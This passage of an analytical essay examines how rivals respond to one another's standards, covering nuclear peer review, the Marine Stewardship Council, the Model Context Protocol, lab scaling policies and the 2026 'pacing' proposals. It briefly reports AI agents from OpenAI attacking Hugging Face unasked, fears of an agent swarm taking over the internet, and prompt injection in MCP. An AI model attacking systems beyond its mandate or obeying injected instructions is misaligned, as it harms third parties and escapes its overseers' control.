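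Kyodo News' *Over 200 defects, concerns found at Chinese nuclear plants* reports that Chinese authorities found at least 200 cases of defective construction or other trouble between 2011 and 2024. Some involved the piping design of a reactor developed by the American company Westinghouse. The number is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a growing industry will have more defects and stricter inspectors will find more of them. Still, the defects are a reason not to treat the absence of a major accident as proof that peer review has worked.

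A better test would use the regulator's safety data to compare plants that WANO has just reviewed with similar plants still waiting for a review. The waiting plants would have had earlier reviews, though, so the test would measure the effect of one more review rather than the effect of membership.

Rivals may also accept inspectors more readily than they adopt the same working practices. In *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices*, Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) examine how Japan, China and South Korea could adopt WANO's recommended practices. They treat the practices as routines that can move between countries, but find that harmonizing them remains difficult.

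### A fish label with a corporate founder

Unilever was one of the world's largest buyers of fish in the 1990s and sold much of it frozen, under brands such as Iglo. In 1992 the cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed after decades of overfishing, which put tens of thousands of people out of work. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's own account (2018), Unilever wanted healthy fish stocks in the future and founded the council with the environmental group WWF in 1997. The council sets a standard for well-managed fisheries, and those that meet it can sell their fish under its blue label.

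As an independent sponsor, WWF could reassure people who suspected Unilever of seeking good publicity. But each founder brought its own critics. Fishing organizations and some governments asked why a multinational and a campaign group should judge how they managed their waters. Advocates for small-scale fishers in poorer countries feared that the label would shut them out of the market. IMD's *Transforming the global fishing industry*, a business school case study, lists "a wide range of less willing stakeholders" among the council's challenges.

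The council became independent of both founders in 1999. IMD also credits the council's managers with new governance structures and more openness toward outside groups. Private certifiers, rather than the council, assess fisheries. In 2006 the council gave the job of accrediting those certifiers to another organization, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's timeline. That year it also became the first organization to meet the United Nations' guidelines for seafood labels.

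Unilever had also tried to bind itself first, promising in 1996 to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. It missed that target, which depended on fishing fleets and governments improving their fisheries so that Unilever could buy enough certified fish. The council certified its first fisheries only in 2000, and Alaska pollock, the world's largest whitefish fishery, qualified in 2005. Fisheries did at least learn from Unilever's promise that certified fish would have a large buyer.

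In 2003, the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's became the first retailer to commit to selling only sustainable fish. Major commitments therefore came after the label separated from Unilever and WWF, which fits the idea that independence helped. But in 1998 there wasn't enough certified fish to fill a retailer's shelves, even if the retailer had trusted Unilever completely. WWF also kept promoting the label after 1999. The separation probably removed an obstacle, but we can't tell from the dates how large it was.

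Some suspicion of the founders remained. The Ecologist's *Behind the eco labels* noted that Unilever had left the council's board but was still funding the council, and reported complaints that the council applied its standards unevenly. Later critics were more concerned about the council itself. According to SeafoodSource, WWF questioned in 2016 whether the organization it had helped create set standards independently and impartially. In 2018, WWF called for faster reforms while still supporting the council's existence.

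By then the label covered about $5 billion in annual sales, and McDonald's and Walmart sold only certified fish in their European and North American locations, as The Maritime Executive's *WWF* (2018) reports. The council's chief executive wanted to certify a third of the world's catch by 2030. Sustainable Fisheries UW (2022), a University of Washington website, put the council's annual income at more than £30 million. Most of that came from royalties on labeled products, so the council earns more when more fish qualifies. The fisheries also choose and pay their own certifiers. All this gave adopters a reason, unrelated to Unilever, to suspect the council, though it doesn't prove that the council lowered its standard to grow.

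### A protocol that rivals adopted before the transfer

The fish label separated from its founders before most of its adoption took place. A more recent standard in AI software, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), followed the opposite order. MCP lets AI models use outside tools and data, such as a company's product database. Anthropic, a frontier lab, released it in November 2024. Without a common protocol, 10 AI applications and 1,000 tools could need a separate connector for every pair, or 10,000 in total. With one, each application and each tool has to support the protocol only once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

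| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 26, 2025 | OpenAI announces support |
| April 2025 | Google announces support |
| May 2025 | Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI join MCP's steering committee |
| December 9, 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to a Linux Foundation body |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called OpenAI's decision to support MCP notable partly because Anthropic was its best-funded startup rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the decision by saying "people love MCP", according to Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" that was quickly becoming an open standard. TinyFish, a software company's news digest, dates Google's decision to April.

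OpenAI adopted MCP about eight and a half months before the transfer, and Google about eight months before. Anthropic hadn't yet shared formal control with either company. Xinhua's *GitHub, Microsoft join Anthropic's MCP steering committee* (2025) and OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) date the changes to MCP's steering committee to May, after both rivals had committed to MCP. So Anthropic didn't need a neutral host to win over its two most important competitors.

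The open-source license probably helped. If Anthropic had tried to change MCP to hurt its competitors, they could have copied the existing version and developed it without Anthropic, which Sender ID's license would not have allowed. Being able to copy it makes $L$ small in the formula above, so adopters have less need for a host to reduce $h$. OpenAI and Google might also have expected Anthropic to give up control eventually, though neither made that a public condition.

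The new host, the Agentic AI Foundation, left technical decisions to the existing maintainers, so the project's blog announced that "for MCP little changes" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction. This arrangement should reassure a company that fears Anthropic, but not a small start-up that fears the largest technology companies as a group.

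The transfer may still have mattered to companies that were planning to depend on MCP for years. An Amazon executive said in the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announcement that a neutral home let developers "invest confidently". Google extended MCP to its own services one day after the transfer (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*). The engineering must have started before the transfer, but Google was backing the new foundation and would have known about the plan for it.

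The foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Some of that growth presumably reflects the popularity of AI agents rather than the foundation's neutrality. Google gave A2A, its protocol for communication between agents, to the Linux Foundation about two months after announcing it, a faster transfer than Anthropic's. A2A had support from more than 150 organizations by July 2025. Both protocols spread quickly, so the timing of the transfer doesn't seem to have been decisive.

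MCP is a compatibility standard, however, and such standards benefit their adopters directly. By December 2025, a company that supported MCP could connect its models to more than 10,000 public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Each new adopter made MCP more useful to the others, companies that ignored it lost access to tools, and any engineer could try it to see whether it worked. A safety standard usually costs its adopters money right away, while much of the benefit goes to the public or to competitors who share the industry's reputation, so a company that ignores the standard may gain an advantage.

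TinyFish reports that researchers identified several vulnerabilities in MCP in April 2025, including prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in outside data take control of a model. Companies kept adopting the protocol anyway. Their willingness to use a rival's software when it was convenient is weak evidence that they would accept a rule from that rival if it slowed them down.

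## How rival AI labs answered one another's safety proposals

Anthropic's competitors adopted the Model Context Protocol because it was useful to them, but they had less to gain from the company's safety proposals. The first of these, in September 2023, was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules about how much protection a model needs before Anthropic may train or release it. Anthropic wanted such rules to be "exportable", meaning that other labs could adopt them, and Anthropic (2026) still uses the word to describe the policy.

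### A policy meant for copying

The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

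OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both labs listed dangerous capabilities, promised to test for them and tied safeguards to the results. Each wrote its own document instead of signing one of Anthropic's, chose its own thresholds and kept the right to revise them, so it didn't have to trust Anthropic or give it credit. It is hard to say how much they copied, because the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

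Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his theory of how such practices spread the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In this account, a lab's reputation among engineers puts pressure on rival executives, even those who may dislike the lab. But this is one executive's recollection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that hadn't influenced their choice.

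All three labs left room to relax their safety commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. Anthropic reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

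These clauses are reasonable one at a time, but together they make every lab's promise depend on the least careful lab. Suppose five labs each have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards, independently of one another. The chance that none of them gives the others an excuse is

$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

### The same idea from governments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Meta, xAI and the Canadian lab Cohere signed, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level, with no exception for cases where a rival was careless. But the companies set their own thresholds, and nobody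 had the power to inspect or punish them.

Meta and xAI both published something by the deadline, though xAI's was a draft that it didn't finish until August 2025. The main idea of Anthropic's policy thus reached two competitors under the names of two governments. This is the AI industry's closest example of a text being proposed again under a different name. But nobody had asked Meta or xAI to sign the original, so there is no earlier refusal to compare their response with.

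It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it follows one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, which they began making to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had said nothing about it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for slower AI development, had experts grade the safety practices of seven companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

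In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that independent experts had written for it. Companies that sign the code can more easily show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright.

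No rival lab had proposed the EU's code of practice, so distrust of a competitor can't explain Meta's refusal to sign it. Meta objected to the text and its legal consequences, as the Canadian chemical companies' lawyers had. xAI's choice is more surprising, since it accepted the safety rules but not the others.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far. The old version defined the safeguards that each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing if it didn't have them, but the new version drops the commitment to pause.

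Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself. Its own commitments are mainly a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but admitted that it had been easy to think the company had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that Anthropic employees had never told him their commitment depended on what other companies did, and that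 the policy had read as unconditional.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took a position in between. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

The change affects how much rivals should believe Anthropic's next proposal. The company may have made a promise when it was easy to keep and dropped it when it became hard. Or it may have learned that stopping alone achieves little while competitors carry on, which is the usual reason for wanting a common rule. Either explanation would lead to the same revision, so adopters can't tell from it which kind of company they are dealing with, as in Benabou and Laroque's model. They do have reason not to rely on a voluntary promise that the proposer can rewrite.

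Anthropic kept revising its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. The company publishes the goals it has completed or changed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to have an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Outsiders can see that it didn't quietly lower the goal, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met, as companies did in the early years of Responsible Care.

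### A letter with no company behind it

The first proposal of summer 2026 came from employees. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28 and had 1,324 signatures from people at frontier AI companies by early August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

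The signers asked only for help developing tools that would make slowing down possible, and did not commit anyone to slowing down. They signed as individuals, which made it easy for people at rival labs to sign the same document but did not bind their employers.

Four days earlier, Microsoft had organized a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. 235 companies backed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days after the letter. Willison reads the Microsoft letter as an attempt to keep governments from limiting such models in the name of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed on one safety issue in the same week that their senior staff agreed on another in a second letter, which suggests that the two labs did not simply reject whatever the other favored.

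### Agreement within hours

On September 12 Amodei backed the idea, both personally and on behalf of his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

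Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and that every frontier lab should act as if the attack "had happened to them". Union Carbide's chairman had called Bhopal an industry issue, but that was his own company's accident. Amodei was volunteering to share the blame for an incident at a competitor, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to agree.

The plan had three steps:

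- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

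Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever the others did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same and didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI "backed the direction".

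Altman endorsed the plan almost at once, although reactive devaluation would predict a less favorable response to a rival's proposal. He and Amodei lead companies that compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, calls Amodei Altman's "arch nemesis". But OpenAI had its own reasons to support the plan. It needed to rebuild confidence after the Hugging Face attack, and outside evaluators could help. The timing also helped, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning about AI.

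But the four executives had agreed to different things. Altman accepted a specific practice that outsiders could later check. Hassabis and Musk supported a general direction, which didn't commit them to any particular action. None of them had accepted a limit on how fast their models could improve, because Amodei hadn't yet proposed a number. Agreement is easiest at this stage, just as the Stanford students liked divestment plans more when the plans were hypothetical. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, and the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

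People outside the labs were quicker to object to the proposer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but his answer to the title's question was "Not Dario Amodei". Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and he would have asked the same about Altman.

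A leading lab can gain from a limit on the pace of AI development if the limit preserves its lead. By Kennard's test, though, a company that mainly wants to burden its domestic rivals shouldn't want a rule that leaves its foreign rivals free. The second step of Amodei's plan would bind American labs before any agreement with China, which is evidence against that motive. But he also wants the United States to keep restricting exports to China, which weakens this evidence because the restrictions would hold back foreign rivals in another way.

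### A long wait for the industry and a short one for Anthropic

In Part 2 of the essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The government could also block training runs and releases. The rest of his outline covered risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which is close to what critics of Anthropic's voluntary policy had been telling him.

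The essay came about six weeks after safety advocates attacked a leaked Anthropic draft bill, which the company promised to revise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This time Amodei wrote that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Philip Morris had wanted to keep its protection from some lawsuits but hadn't said so publicly. Openly refusing such protection is better evidence of good faith, although Congress would ultimately decide whether companies get it.

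Anthropic would also observe a trial waiting period on its own, and it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, according to Landymore. He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

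But the trial wait is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He first took Amodei to be offering to slow down to 50, but now thought the offer was closer to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to 84 days.

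*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Wait before using each new model for research | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 37 days |
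| 60 days (minimum in the proposed law) | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Extending the line between the two estimates suggests that a full year's delay would require a wait of about six months after every model. This extrapolation is rough, and the model behind the estimates is uncertain, but the proposed rule falls so far short of the stated aim that the details don't matter much.

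If the delay had badly hurt Anthropic's prospects, its share price should have fallen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Other news could have moved them, and investors may have welcomed better security or expected to profit from a law that cost competitors more. The six weeks are a larger sacrifice than the 14 days, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose a delay or needed it anyway.

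In Denicolò's model, early compliance provides evidence that a rule is workable. A 14-day trial can show that a lab is able to keep a new model away from its researchers for two weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether a lab could do so for 90 days while a competitor catches up.

Most early critics thought Amodei had asked for too little, not that he was the wrong person to ask. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate such an agreement. These objections concern the proposal's content, so they would also have applied if OpenAI had made it.

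### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Amodei wanted to limit the speed of development instead. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

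The education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the memo "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if somebody other than the lab decides when the safeguards are sufficient, but fairly accurate if each lab decides for itself. Anthropic's experience with the RSP shows how a lab's promise about safeguards can change.

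A limit on capability also needs a measure of capability. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Text reaches a model in small pieces. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \quad \text{and} \quad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

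A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements. He admitted that these gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He linked the word "shared" to Amodei's September essay. By publishing the measurements, OpenAI made a real sacrifice, and a more specific one than signing a letter. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added "More than Anthropic did!", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

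Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing system would need to mitigate. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. A lab could therefore make its models more capable at that stage without getting closer to a limit on loss.

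*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, an independent study by Ivanov, compared open-weight models whose base versions predicted text equally well. Newer ones were still more capable, and their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If frontier labs are similar, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading labs' models, and it could easily overstate the cap's effect, since labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

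Kaplan's reply is a good example of an objection to content, because his reservations are about the measure itself and would apply whoever had proposed it. He didn't dismiss the idea, and he shared Anthropic's data when a rival who wanted the idea to fail could have kept the data secret and waited. Pachocki hadn't proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan himself describes the plan as relying on "loss and other measurements".

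Even if the labs agree to measure perplexity, they can compare results only if they run the same test, because perplexity depends on which text the model has to predict and how the lab splits it into pieces. Someone has to choose the text and keep it out of everyone's training data. This should be a neutral host, because if either lab did it, the other would have to trust that lab.

### Who could stop a release

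*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large companies in a table. It was published on November 2, so the table doesn't include the proposals of November 30. The position listed for Microsoft dates from 2023.

| Company | Who would judge a new model | Could they stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Yes, if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe |
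| OpenAI | An existing federal testing center | OpenAI didn't say |
| Microsoft | A new licensing body | Yes, by refusing a license |
| Google | The developer, which would certify the model to an industry-funded body | Not at the government's discretion |
| Meta | Nobody before release | No |

Google has endorsed the direction of Amodei's proposal without accepting a binding rule. Hassabis supported Amodei in September, and on November 30 he endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google's own plan for the United States is much softer than Amodei's. It would create a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would check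 companies once a year, at first mainly to see whether they had followed their own stated process.

Such an audit can't catch a hazard that the procedures leave out, a weakness it shares with the audits of the American Petroleum Institute's safety center. Google disagrees with the content of Amodei's rules, specifically with letting an official block a model, and its position doesn't seem to rest on any view of Anthropic. Hassabis's wish for slower development is consistent with Google's opposition to that power, but a legislator would have been wrong to read his September statement as Google's support for the rules.

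Meta disagreed with the premise. In "The Future Is for Everyone", Mark Zuckerberg argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in the essay, though Meta was the only one of the five to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

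Meta probably objects to the rules themselves more than to who proposes them, although Zuckerberg also wants a balance of power that favors individuals, which could sound like a complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI. A year earlier, Meta had refused similar rules in the EU's code, which independent experts wrote and both of those labs signed. Meta also has an interest in opposing a compulsory wait, because it would hurt a lab that is trying to catch up more than one that is ahead.

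Cohere is the rival most likely to have objected to the proposers themselves. Pielemeier and colleagues cite its post "Who gets to define the rules for AI" as an example of pushback from a competitor, and the title is about who writes the rules. Cohere had accepted shared rules when others were in charge of them, signing both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code. Its objection could therefore reflect distrust of larger rivals as rule makers. Self-interest would explain it equally well, because audits and embedded evaluators are largely fixed costs, which burden Cohere more than the far larger Anthropic or OpenAI. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing how Cohere responded if a government proposed Amodei's rules word for word.

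## How Washington answered the AI labs' proposals

Rival labs mostly argued with what Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed, but many people in Washington also objected to the companies themselves. Three days after Amodei's September essay, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that most people agreed the industry needed oversight but few trusted the labs or the safety advocates who had come from them.

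The most prominent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council of science advisers. Since 2025, including several times in 2026, he has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, an accusation that can be partly checked.

### Who would pay for the rules

On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sacks called the proposed rules "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to VandeHei and Allen. He said they wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building. This is the familiar argument about raising rivals' fixed costs.

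Amodei had already answered a version of this in August. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most capable models.

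A lot depends on where the threshold is. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, set it at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) during training, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks pointed out that leading models use about $10^{27}$, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

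A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each and runs them at 40% of their top speed. Training a model at the $10^{25}$-operation threshold then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Suppose also that the rules cost every covered company $10 million a year, and that each company trains one model a year.

| Operations in training | Approximate cost of training | Cost of the rules as a share of it |
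| --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{25}$ | $14 million | 71% |
| $10^{26}$ | $140 million | 7% |
| $10^{27}$ | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

The $10 million figure is hypothetical, and training isn't a company's only expense. But Sacks's argument is clearly strong at the bottom of this range and weak at the top. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, starts at $10^{26}$ operations and puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test would protect most start-ups even if the computing threshold were too low. Without one, a fixed threshold would cover smaller companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

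Exemptions also have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and customize until few safeguards remain. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks would cover many of these models.

Kahn thinks the public is better off with safety rules even if they favor big companies somewhat. He cites a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Restaurant chains probably comply more easily than family restaurants, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn makes a similar point about cars in response to Sacks, who had compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles. These examples show that an industry can stay competitive under safety rules. They are weaker evidence for AI, which has only a handful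 of leading firms, although the cost of computing has done far more than regulation to keep that number small.

Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Exemptions for small firms wouldn't solve this problem, because companies such as Meta are behind the leading labs but too large for any exemption.

None of this proves what Amodei intends. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who had criticized him harshly in August, said in September that Amodei was surely sincere, although his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". This is probably the most useful form of the criticism, because legislators can then examine the rules' effects without deciding whether Amodei is honest.

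People who agree that regulatory capture is a danger draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks wants no new regulator. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration could also explain some of the hostility. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and officials who were already fighting with a company had less reason to read its proposals generously. But that dispute can't have started Sacks's criticism, which dates from the year before, and his answer to OpenAI in September was much the same as his answer to Anthropic.

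### Permission to slow down together

Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could talk to each other about safety. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

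This view has some merit. Labs can do a lot for safety without an exemption, as Altman said at the time and Anthropic showed by letting in outside evaluators and delaying its own training. One would also expect a cartel to agree to hold back new products, since companies can charge more when they all offer less.

But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. Such an agreement between competitors might break the law. A lab that slows down alone avoids that legal risk but may lose customers to labs that don't slow down, which is why Amodei wanted a common limit.

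Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026).

The subscribers' lawsuit may be hard to win. US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even a self-serving one, so the subscribers would probably need to show that the labs had agreed among themselves to slow down. But a company that loses a private antitrust case owes three times the damages, so a cautious lawyer could sincerely want an exemption before letting executives from rival labs discuss how fast to train their models.

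Even without an antitrust exemption, companies can ask the US Justice Department whether it expects to challenge a plan, much as Canada's competition authority gave its view on Responsible Care. But the department's answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. A law that made every lab wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a statute. Amodei proposed such a law in November, and Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture.

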